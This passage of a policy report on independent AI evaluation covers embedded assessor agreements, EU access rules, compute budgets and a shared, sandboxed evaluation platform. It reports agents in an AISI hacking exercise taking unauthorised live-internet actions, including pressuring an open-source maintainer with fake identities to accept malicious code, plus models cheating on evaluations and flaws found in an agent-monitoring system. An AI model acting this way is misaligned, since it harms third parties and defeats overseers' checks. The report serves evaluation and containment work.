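METR is at the third level. In October 2026, six of its staff had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices, and its redactions must be narrow. SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

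These terms are better for evaluators than the ones the companies first sought. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over publication because they feared published findings would reveal trade secrets. According to Reuters' source, Anthropic then became more open in negotiations. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

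Anthropic also says that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its own arrangements show how hard this condition is to apply literally. Anthropic pays Faculty for its evaluation work, although Faculty's owner, Accenture, is large enough to manage without any one client. METR takes no such payment, but its six embedded staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's machines. The condition can sensibly be read to mean that an evaluator must be able to survive the end of the relationship. On that reading, large donor commitments protect METR's independence better than good intentions would protect a small group's.

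### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activity of models. In terms quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI says Apollo Research and Transluce will get the tools and compute they need for independent testing, while METR will work within agreed resources.

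Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and a workspace, and that Transluce and its staff accept no payment. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Team or duration | Publication |
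|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | 6 people | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | 6 people, 4 months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – |
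| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | 6 weeks from early December | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal activity of models during training | – | Some findings, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits Transluce, which has access to at least one such model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can also take disagreements there. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and describe its working conditions according to AEF-1. The two organisations plan a deeper assessment in early 2027.

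Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research leaves anything OpenAI employees tell it out of its reports unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so.

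### What critics and the company say

Many safety researchers think these agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Evaluators at Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

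Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the arrangement, arguing that it makes it easy for the company to hide things. Because the dismissals reportedly concerned information shared with outside collaborators, he thinks they could discourage current staff from speaking freely.

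Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December 2026 that Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which may leave the team unable to answer its main questions.

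OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The company has reasonable grounds for some restrictions, since an evaluator on site will see trade secrets by accident and details of a security system could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce these risks by vetting evaluators, limiting what they take off site and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. They also think physical access can be safer than remote access, because sensitive material never leaves the building. To handle disputes over scope,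 they would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work and require the developer to give a reason for each refusal.

None of these agreements publicly guarantees a specific amount of compute. "The tools and compute needed" could mean several hundred million tokens or several hundred billion. Evaluators who have the right to describe their conditions could publish the amount in their reports.

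### What European law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access from the developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what the Commission can ask for.

The Commission can specify minimum performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much it processes in a given time). In the earlier example, it could require two million tokens a minute for its experts alone instead of a share of a common endpoint. It can also ask for:

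- the model's parameters and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- tools to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs;
- any level of access that the developer's employees have.

Developers must provide access by a deadline and without technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make them stop logging its activity, which would protect secret test questions. The regulation does not set a price for the compute or specify who pays for it.

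These rights belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a nonprofit or university cannot use them directly to run its own test. It could apply when the Commission invites experts, and the Commission may keep a standing list from which it can choose without a new competition. If chosen, a small group might test a closed model with speed and access that developers rarely offer it, but it would still need its own tasks, staff and security arrangements.

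The experts must be independent of any AI developer. The Commission has to consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, as well as contracts with any developer, including the one under test, over at least the previous 12 months. It weighs these factors, so a past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. But METR, Apollo Research and Transluce learned much of what they know through agreements with developers, and the Commission could reasonably count supplied compute as a shared resource. Applying the criteria strictly would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Developers may also object to an appointment if they give reasons.

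Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires companies that sign the code to ensure that qualified independent external evaluators test their models. The developer arranges the evaluation, so the evaluator still has to negotiate with the company it will assess. Illinois's SB 315 similarly requires large developers to retain a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance. Both rules create work for evaluators without giving them a source of compute or the power to demand access.

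### Does free compute bias the findings?

METR's record is evidence against the simplest worry, that evaluators will go easy on a company that gives them tokens and office space. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the report does not adequately support that conclusion. In October, METR published new vulnerabilities it had found with Redwood Research in OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents.

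The evidence is limited because published reports don't show whether anyone softened a study or decided against proposing one. METR can also be blunt more easily than most evaluators, because it has rich donors and a reputation that makes developers want its approval. A five-person group that gets all its tokens from one developer would risk more by criticizing that developer.

A proper test of independence would compare evaluators who studied the same model, some with the developer's compute and some with their own. Nobody appears to have done this. Dave and colleagues say such questions are hard to study because answering them requires knowing what would have happened under other arrangements. Their study simulates the market for AI evaluation, with language models playing companies, funders and regulators, but it examines secret test questions, not evaluators' independence. They do warn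 that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them or buy their services.

Goodfire's ties to OpenAI can be hard to classify. Its work will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may be sound, but someone who wants an outside judgement of OpenAI should give more weight to Transluce or METR.

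When developers supply the compute, the size of the allowance probably biases results more than the evaluator's gratitude does. A small token budget distorts the result even if the evaluator is honest, usually in the developer's favour, because most readers take a failed attack as a sign of safety. Evaluators can expose this bias without anyone's permission by reporting how many tokens each run used and whether the success rate was still rising at the limit, as AISI does with its curves.

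Other problems need different safeguards, and none solves all of them.

| How supply can distort an evaluation | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator softens a finding to keep its income | No payment tied to results, no equity, other sources of money | It still wants access to the next model |
| The compute allowance is too small | Minimum throughput, published token budgets | The evaluator may lack time or staff to use more |
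| The developer narrows the questions | The evaluator publishes its requests and the refusals | Nobody answers the missing questions |
| The developer removes evidence from the report | Narrow redactions that the evaluator can question | Readers cannot check the hidden evidence |
| The developer chooses a friendly evaluator | A pooled fund or appointment by a public body | Someone has to choose the evaluators well |

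Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small to support enough testing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Evaluators' budgets would no longer depend on the particular company they were testing, but the money would still come from the industry, so their independence would depend heavily on who ran the fund.

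A fund could buy tokens for any model on sale, but it could not buy access to an unreleased one. The commenter who recalled Anthropic's early work with METR suggested that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too, or a government-approved auditor if the rule became law. Companies could adopt this rule through public agreements, and a login tool could let the evaluator see when permissions changed. The rule would end the negotiation over when testing may start. With only one account, though, the evaluator would also need a guaranteed rate limit to run anything like AISI's 50-million-token tests.

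## What would a shared evaluation platform have to provide?

An evaluator who gets a generous rate limit on a closed model still needs software to run the test, a safe place for the agent to work and someone who can fix things when they break. In June 2026, AISI published an *Engineering Playbook* about the systems behind its evaluations, and said that every team attempting serious evaluation develops much of this from scratch. It covers five layers: evaluation software, isolation, connections to the companies that provide models, a workspace with data and compute, and hosting for the largest open-weight models.

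AISI built these for its own staff. A platform for many small organisations needs the same parts, plus a fair queue, shared records and barriers between groups that may not know each other.

### Chips and the queue

The platform has to either reserve chips for new releases, which leaves them idle for most of the year, or run a batch queue, where waiting can use up much of the time a group has for its tests.

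Preemption, which lets urgent jobs interrupt others, avoids most of this trade-off. Suppose the platform normally fills its chips with batch jobs, such as training models with planted flaws, that save their progress every 30 minutes. When a developer releases a large open-weight model, the scheduler stops the batch jobs, gives the chips to the release tests for two weeks and then restarts the batch jobs from their last save. Each batch job loses at most half an hour of computing, although its results may be delayed by two weeks. The platform would have to decide in advance which releases count as urgent, because every group will want its own to qualify.

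EvalHub, software that Red Hat described in May 2026, provides part of this. It runs each benchmark as a separate job on a shared cluster, works with limits on how much each group can use, and keeps the groups' data separate. But it needs an existing cluster, and each job sends its questions to a model endpoint that the user specifies, so EvalHub provides neither chips nor models.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has chips, but evaluators would have to share them. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* lists government, universities, start-ups and small businesses among the machine's users. Those users also work on robotics and other subjects, so evaluators would need an agreement giving them priority when a new model comes out.

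### Open-weight models that stay the same

The same open-weight model can perform differently depending on who hosts it. In August 2025, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, discussed one 120-billion-parameter model's scores at several cloud companies. Microsoft confirmed that the model scored 80% on its service because old serving software ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium. Microsoft then fixed the problem, but anyone who had tested the model there earlier had unknowingly measured a weaker version.

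Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reported on Kimi's developer site that Kimi K2 also performed inconsistently across API vendors, and it released a benchmark for checking vendors. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a later version, which gives scores from the company's own API for other hosts to match, such as 98.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

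A platform should keep the model files, serving software, prompt format and default settings the same for every evaluation. Before opening an endpoint, staff would run the developer's check. They would also attach a fingerprint to every result, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Old versions are cheap to keep. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, storing Kimi K3's 1.56 TB costs about $31 a month, so evaluators could rerun it whenever a test changes.

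The platform also needs a policy on how far to compress models. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits Kimi K3 on one eight-chip H200 server instead of two. A milder conversion, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, scored within two standard errors of the published results on all four benchmarks its makers tried. This suggests that average performance holds up, but rare failures could become more common with little effect on benchmark scores. A sensible rule would be to use compressed copies for pilots and the developer's released files for final results.

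### A gateway to closed models

Requests to closed models would go through a gateway, a program that sits between the harness and the developers' APIs. It holds the access keys, counts each group's tokens, blocks requests from a group that has used up its budget and keeps a log. AISI's playbook includes a gateway for auditing and cost control.

Moonshot, an open-source testing tool from Singapore with no connection to Moonshot AI, connects to models through their APIs, runs ready-made sets of tests called cookbooks and generates adversarial prompts automatically, according to the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains it. Its *moonshot-data* repository lists connectors for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, but users have to supply their own keys, so a student still needs an account, credits and a high enough rate limit.

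A shared gateway could hold API keys for every group, and its operator could negotiate one high rate limit and a promise that the developer will not keep the test questions. But Anthropic acts when an account's rate of violations passes a threshold, so one group's hacking test could get every group on the account cut off. Separate accounts for hazardous work would limit the damage.

The gateway must also never return a stored answer to a repeated request, even to save money, because evaluators repeat runs to see how much the answers vary. It can reuse the developer's cached processing of the input, since the model still writes a new answer.

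### The harness and the sandboxes

Inspect is the obvious default harness. More than 240 people have contributed code to it, and Apollo Research abandoned its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. METR has built a cloud platform on top of it. But Inspect is only software, so its users still have to find the compute and the models.

The *Evaluation Platform Reference Stack* from the AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and research institutions, combines EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness with IBM's Unitxt. Unitxt lets people define a test as a description instead of a program, so others can use the test without running a stranger's code. That would be valuable on a shared platform, where any uploaded program could be an attack. This approach probably suits tests with fixed questions better than tests of agents, whose tasks usually need their own code. The AI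 Alliance describes the platform as under development, and its page is still missing examples.

AI Alliance's *The Evaluation Reference Stack*, which is aimed at business developers who are not evaluation experts, argues that no evaluation tool has become a widely used standard. Among specialist evaluators, Inspect is now close to being one. A shared platform does not have to require a single tool. EvalHub accepts almost any harness, and platform staff could fully support Inspect while letting groups bring other harnesses at their own risk.

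A harness can also make a written standard easier to follow. Singapore is gradually adding to Moonshot the tests recommended in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, its media and technology regulator.

With agents, Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, so the sandbox needs no internet connection to reach the model. The toolkit offers three ways to build one:

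- Docker containers keep programs apart but share the host machine's operating system.
- Kubernetes starts and stops containers across many servers as demand changes.
- Proxmox runs full virtual machines, each with its own operating system, for high-risk tests.

AISI's accompanying guidance covers which tools the agent may use, how well the sandbox protects the host machine and what the agent can reach over the network. An evaluator has to make these decisions for every test, and a small group may have no one who has done so before.

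### Run records and private tests

After one group runs an agent through a benchmark, others can reuse the record to choose a smaller set of tasks, check a judge or look for cheating. EvalHub saves each job's settings and scores, along with a copy of the output that nobody can alter later. It also filters every database request by group, which suits rival departments in one company but doesn't provide for sharing between groups. Evaljobs, which AISI lists as an Inspect extension, runs evaluations on Hugging Face's chips and shares the results and code. A platform could publish its records in the Every Eval Ever format so that other software can read them.

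Full records can't be public because they contain the test questions, and the record of a hacking test may contain a working attack. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but using "selective disclosure" for dangerous material. A platform could do this by splitting each record into three levels of access. Anyone could see the model version, the settings, and the score with its margin of error. Member groups could also see which tasks the agent passed, under neutral labels that don't reveal what the tasks contain. Only the test's owner and a few vetted reviewers could read the full text.

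A shared platform would also have to keep private tests confidential. Moonshot runs on the user's own computers and accepts the user's own questions (AI Verify Foundation, 2024), so a private test stays private but nobody else benefits from it. On a shared platform, the owner could deposit the questions and let other groups request a score without reading them.

The platform would have to limit how many times a group can submit systems for scoring on secret tasks. Suppose a group submits 100 scaffolds that are all equally good and reports the best score on 200 secret tasks. With the run-to-run variance of 0.10 used earlier, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the best of 100 would be about 5.6 points too high on average, by chance alone.

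### Support staff

AISI's playbook explains how to build the systems, but a shared platform also needs staff to run them. They have to load and check new models, keep the harness working, decide which jobs are too dangerous for which machines, and repair servers during release tests, even at night.

Staff could save compute as well. France's evaluation institute advises groups with few resources to start from the decision a result will inform, and to run light tests before heavier ones. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are already good enough. A statistician who helps ten groups use such tools could help them more than several extra chips would.

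### Why isolation has to be the default

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools. The developers' filters against hacking were switched off, as is common in such tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

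In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to CyberScoop, agents in earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had also been trying to solve a challenge, so the problem isn't limited to one institute.

The agents overstepped through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. The sandbox did not fail, and no agent tried to break out of it. General network monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the agents as they worked. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were right.

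A mistake like this would be more disruptive on a shared platform. AISI responded by stopping all related evaluations and cutting off its own staff's access to the most capable models. If ten groups shared the machines, one group's careless setting could halt the other nine during a release test. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used, so those runs violated the assumption of independence behind the usual margins of error.

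The platform should start every sandbox with no outside connection and make evaluators justify each exception. Agents can install tools from copies on the platform's own servers. Tasks that need the web can use saved pages, or a filter that allows reading from listed sites and blocks everything else. AISI has drawn similar lessons. It now treats internet access as something to justify, is building finer network controls into its simulated networks, and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

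Isolation makes some tests less realistic, since a real attacker has the internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that, after recent containment failures, safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real systems, and that evaluators should disclose this limitation with their results. That seems the right compromise for a platform whose users vary in skill. The few tests that need the open internet should be left to an organisation that can watch every run.

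The sandbox should also reveal as little as possible about who is running it. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name and a staff member's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently, and on a shared platform it might also learn about other groups' work.

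### Tiers by hazard

Applying the strictest rules to everything would make harmless work slow and expensive. The platform could use four tiers instead.

| Tier | Typical work | Isolation | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Fixed questions, automated judging | Ordinary accounts, no agent code | Any approved group |
| Contained | Software agents, agents that train models | Containers, no internet, local copies of tools | Approved projects |
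| Hazardous | Hacking tests, models without safety training | Virtual machines on separate servers, no outside connection, live monitoring | Named and vetted people, for a fixed period |
| Secret | Closed parameters, unpublished software flaws | Secure enclave or the developer's own site | Groups that both owners accept |

A job's tier would depend on its most dangerous part. An agent attempting a public hacking benchmark belongs in the hazardous tier even though the benchmark contains no secrets. If a group fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing harmful requests, the new copy has to stay in that tier too. Before admitting a new model to the contained tier, staff could run AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers.

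The NAIRR Task Force proposed only two zones, one open and one secure. It recommended the Five Safes, a framework for separately assessing whether projects, people, settings, data and outputs are safe. These criteria work well for evaluation, but the two zones don't, because the secure one is not meant for containing dangerous agents.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) also support rules that vary with the risk. Their study for RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had support from Google. It links types of access to closed models with seven security risks, including theft of the model and leaked passwords. It links access to the computers that run the model with six of these risks, and sending queries with three. One of the seven is access that continues after the work has ended, so accounts on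 the platform should expire with each project. All seven concern what people do with access, and a platform for testing agents also has to consider what the agent might do.

### Secure enclaves

The secret tier has to work for developers and evaluators who don't trust each other. A developer doesn't want outsiders to copy its parameters, and an evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its questions and train on them. Each could give its secret to the platform, but then both would have to trust the platform's staff.

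A secure enclave is an area of a computer's memory that the chip keeps encrypted, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Several recent AI chips support this. A test would work as follows:

1. Both owners read the program that will run the test and agree on its fingerprint.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave and signs a statement of the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. Each owner checks the statement and then sends the enclave a key to its own encrypted files, the parameters from one side and the tasks from the other.
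4. The program runs the test, releases only the results that both sides agreed on and erases the rest.

The developer learns the score but never sees the questions, and the evaluator never sees the model's parameters. The results are also far too small to contain a hidden copy of the model, since passes and failures on 200 tasks amount to 200 bits, while a trillion parameters at one byte each take up eight trillion bits.

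Both sides still have to trust the chipmaker and their own understanding of the program. Large models also need encrypted links between chips. Developers are unlikely to send their best models to someone else's servers, even if the models are encrypted. It may be easier to put the enclave in the developer's own data centre and send the encrypted tasks there. The platform would then supply the program and check the chip's attestation, and the developer would supply the compute.

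The more serious drawback is that an enclave hides the run records. If only a score leaves the enclave, nobody can see how the model got it, including whether it cheated. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated, and AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. An automated judge inside the enclave could flag suspicious runs, and the two owners could agree to let the evaluator read the records once the model is public. For now, enclaves suit fixed questions with automatic scoring much better than they suit agents.

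### A year's budget

Running sixteen chips for a year takes 140,160 GPU-hours, which would cost about $350,000 at the $2.50 per GPU-hour used so far. That price now looks low. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

| Chips | Price per GPU-hour | Cost for a year | Do Kimi K3's parameters fit? |
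|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 | $2.50 | $350,000 | No |
| 16 H100 | $4.50 | $631,000 | No |
| 16 H200 | $5.40 | $757,000 | Yes |
| 8 B300 | $9.50 | $666,000 | Yes |

A one-year contract would normally cost less than paying these hourly rates. Still, a platform that wants to host the largest open-weight models should expect to pay roughly twice the $350,000. The budget below uses the H200s because two servers can also host two smaller models at once when no big release is under way.

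| Item | Assumption | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16 H200s, always on | $757,000 |
| Sandboxes | 400 cores and 1.6 TB of memory, enough for 200 agents | $116,000 |
| Storage | 200 TB at $20 per terabyte per month | $48,000 |
| Tokens for closed models | 100 sweeps at $3,000 each | $300,000 |
| Staff | Five people at $200,000 each, including overheads | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | $2,221,000 |

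The sandbox figure uses Nebius' prices for processors and memory, while the storage, token and staff figures are illustrative. Staff cost more than the chips. If the platform could still get chips at $2.50, the total would fall only to about $1.8 million.

The token figure is the least certain. It covers ten sweeps for each of ten groups, priced as in the software-repair example with caching. A single study on the scale of AISI's work on token budgets could use up to 330 billion tokens, which would cost $132,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra even if all of them were cached input. The platform would have to ration tokens more strictly than GPU-hours, because each token used adds to the cost, while a chip costs the same whether or not it is used.

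Sharing saves money because a model takes up the same chips whether one agent uses it or two hundred. Suppose ten groups each need a large open-weight model for 60 days a year, and each uses a tenth of what the 16 chips can process. If they rented separately, each would pay about $124,000, for a total of $1.24 million. One shared endpoint would cost $757,000 for the year. It could serve all ten groups even if they all tested the same new model at once, but would then have no spare capacity.

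The shared endpoint saves money only if the groups use the model for more than 36.5 days each. At 30 days each, separate rentals would cost $622,000, less than the shared endpoint. Below the break-even point, the platform would have to fill the idle time with batch work or rent the chips for only part of the year. Groups would also have to agree on which model to load, since 16 H200s hold only one model the size of Kimi K3 at a time.

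Shared staff can pay off sooner. If each of the ten groups would otherwise spend half an engineer's time on hosting and security, that work alone would cost them $1 million in total, as much as the platform's whole team costs, and none would have a security specialist.

### Don't commercial clouds already sell this?

Cloud companies already rent out chips and virtual machines, host open-weight models and sell storage. They are the better choice for an evaluator who wants to put public questions to a popular open-weight model, because a commercial host spreads the cost of the model over many customers. In the earlier example, 2,000 agent runs on a cheap model cost $380, while the platform's 16 chips would cost about $2,070 a day.

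Clouds are a less reliable source of GPUs when demand is high. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for GPUs in spring 2026 and a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* later reported that renting an H200 cost 160% more than in January. Ten groups could avoid both shortages and price increases by signing a one-year contract together.

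Cloud companies don't normally sell everything evaluators need. A cloud company may change its serving software without telling anyone, as Microsoft did. Its security protects customers from one another but doesn't check whether a customer's agent has gone beyond its task. AISI's agents contacted strangers even though they ran in virtual machines. Renting a server also doesn't give a group other evaluators' run records or a way to test on their secret tasks.

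The platform could therefore buy its lower layers and build only the upper ones. It could rent chips from a cloud company on a yearly contract, as Nvidia plans to do for its British pledge, and use EvalHub for the queue and Inspect for the tests. Its staff would then focus on checking model versions, monitoring agents, and maintaining the records and private tests. If commercial hosts start to guarantee fixed versions at a stable price, the platform could stop running its own endpoint, except for fine-tuning, studies of internal activity, and tests too secret to send to another company.

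## Who should control a shared platform?

Ten small groups that share sixteen chips depend less on the developers they test, but they depend on whoever runs the chips. The operator can decide which group goes first when a large model comes out, and whether a group whose findings annoy a donor keeps its account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how arrangements like this one divide control over evaluations, using African projects and joint tests by government institutes.

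### The PAAI framework

Adan and colleagues break the problem into four parts, whose initials spell PAAI:

- Power has two components. Design authority means deciding which harms to test for, with which tasks, metrics and scoring rules. Infrastructure authority means controlling the compute, data, funding and model access.
- Access covers the terms of use, such as who is eligible, how long the access lasts and whether the evaluator runs the models itself.
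- Adequacy means that the resources are sufficient for the test and that the test fits the place whose risks it is supposed to measure.
- Independence means that the evaluator can choose what to test, run it, publish the results and repeat it on later models without anyone else's approval.

A researcher who writes ten tasks for another institute's test has some design authority because she chose the content, but the institute still decides what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Adan and colleagues record credit, such as co-authorship, separately from independence. AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation, while PAAI describes the arrangements behind it.

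Combining the two kinds of power gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or mostly | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in joint tests |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
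| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | The EU AI Office in a joint test |

An evaluator has full infrastructure authority only if no provider can choose to withdraw the resources during the funded period. A foundation grant meets this condition, while a cloud company's free credits give only partial authority. Time on a shared platform would probably also give only partial authority if the operator could close accounts at will, because the evaluator would depend on the operator's discretion instead of the developer's.

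### Evidence from African projects

Adan and colleagues looked for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 and found twelve with enough public documentation. Three researchers coded each project separately and then settled their disagreements. Two of the twelve were critiques that ran no models.

Only two projects had both kinds of authority, and both reached high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied how much speech data a model needs for two African languages. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the study's roughly 20 GPU-hours, which would cost about $50 at $2.50 an hour. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, on their own computers and paid cloud services.

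Three benchmarks designed by African researchers ran on other people's infrastructure and were only partly independent. One of them, IrokoBench, drew its support from five short-term sources. Another, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI, where several of its co-authors worked. Lelapa AI was also only partly independent, because Microsoft could have withdrawn the credits that paid for its eight chips.

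Some institutions have had little say in research for reasons other than a lack of compute. Hospitals in five African countries provided ultrasound scans for a University of Barcelona study, and the university did all the analysis on one consumer-grade graphics card. Free chips would not have given the hospitals a say in the study's design.

Adan and colleagues' main finding is that design authority alone never led to more than partial independence, but they acknowledge that their definitions build in part of this link. They define partial independence as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw, so a project with only design authority could hardly score higher. The time limits on access are more useful evidence. Every project that relied on outside infrastructure had one, and none of the access programmes those projects used renews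 automatically.

### Evidence from joint tests

Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests by the international network whose guidance for evaluators appeared in 2026. The tests took place in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Most of the network's members are from rich countries, so a pattern like the African one would be harder to explain by poverty.

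| Institute | Tests with a recorded role | Tests it led or co-led | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| United States, Japan | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, Korea, EU AI Office | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's design role grew from labelling and analysing answers in Kiswahili in February 2025 to writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation in July. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, supplied the scoring guides and led the analysis. Australia, France and Korea also helped design the July test, but they ran models too.

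Canada, which translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, also has no recorded model runs, so national income doesn't explain the division. The automated judges in the July test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this had little control over the judges.

The evidence comes only from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work. The lack of a record does not prove that Canada or Kenya ran nothing, and either may have preferred to specialise in languages. Two of the three joint tests are also among the twelve African cases, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

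### Turning the findings into rules

Adan and colleagues derive conditions for joint tests and access programmes, and check Kenya's role in the July 2025 test against them. The last column gives suggested equivalents for a shared platform.

| Condition | Kenya in July 2025 | On a shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one harm category or family of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met | Each group leads one strand of any shared test it joins |
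| Each participant gets compute and model access directly | Not met | Each group has its own account and starts its own jobs |
| Written terms last several years | Not reported | Three-year allocations that the operator can end only for listed reasons, with a right of appeal |
| Tasks fit local risks, and people check the automated judges in each language | Partly met | Money for human graders in the members' languages |
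| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met | No approval before publication, and copies of all tasks, settings and run records |

When a large open-weight model comes out, the platform could fine-tune one copy for everybody. A Kenyan group might lead the tests for mobile payment fraud, while another leads the hacking tests. Each group would choose its own tasks and scoring, but they would all use the same model files and report in the same format.

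### An agency, a consortium or a nonprofit

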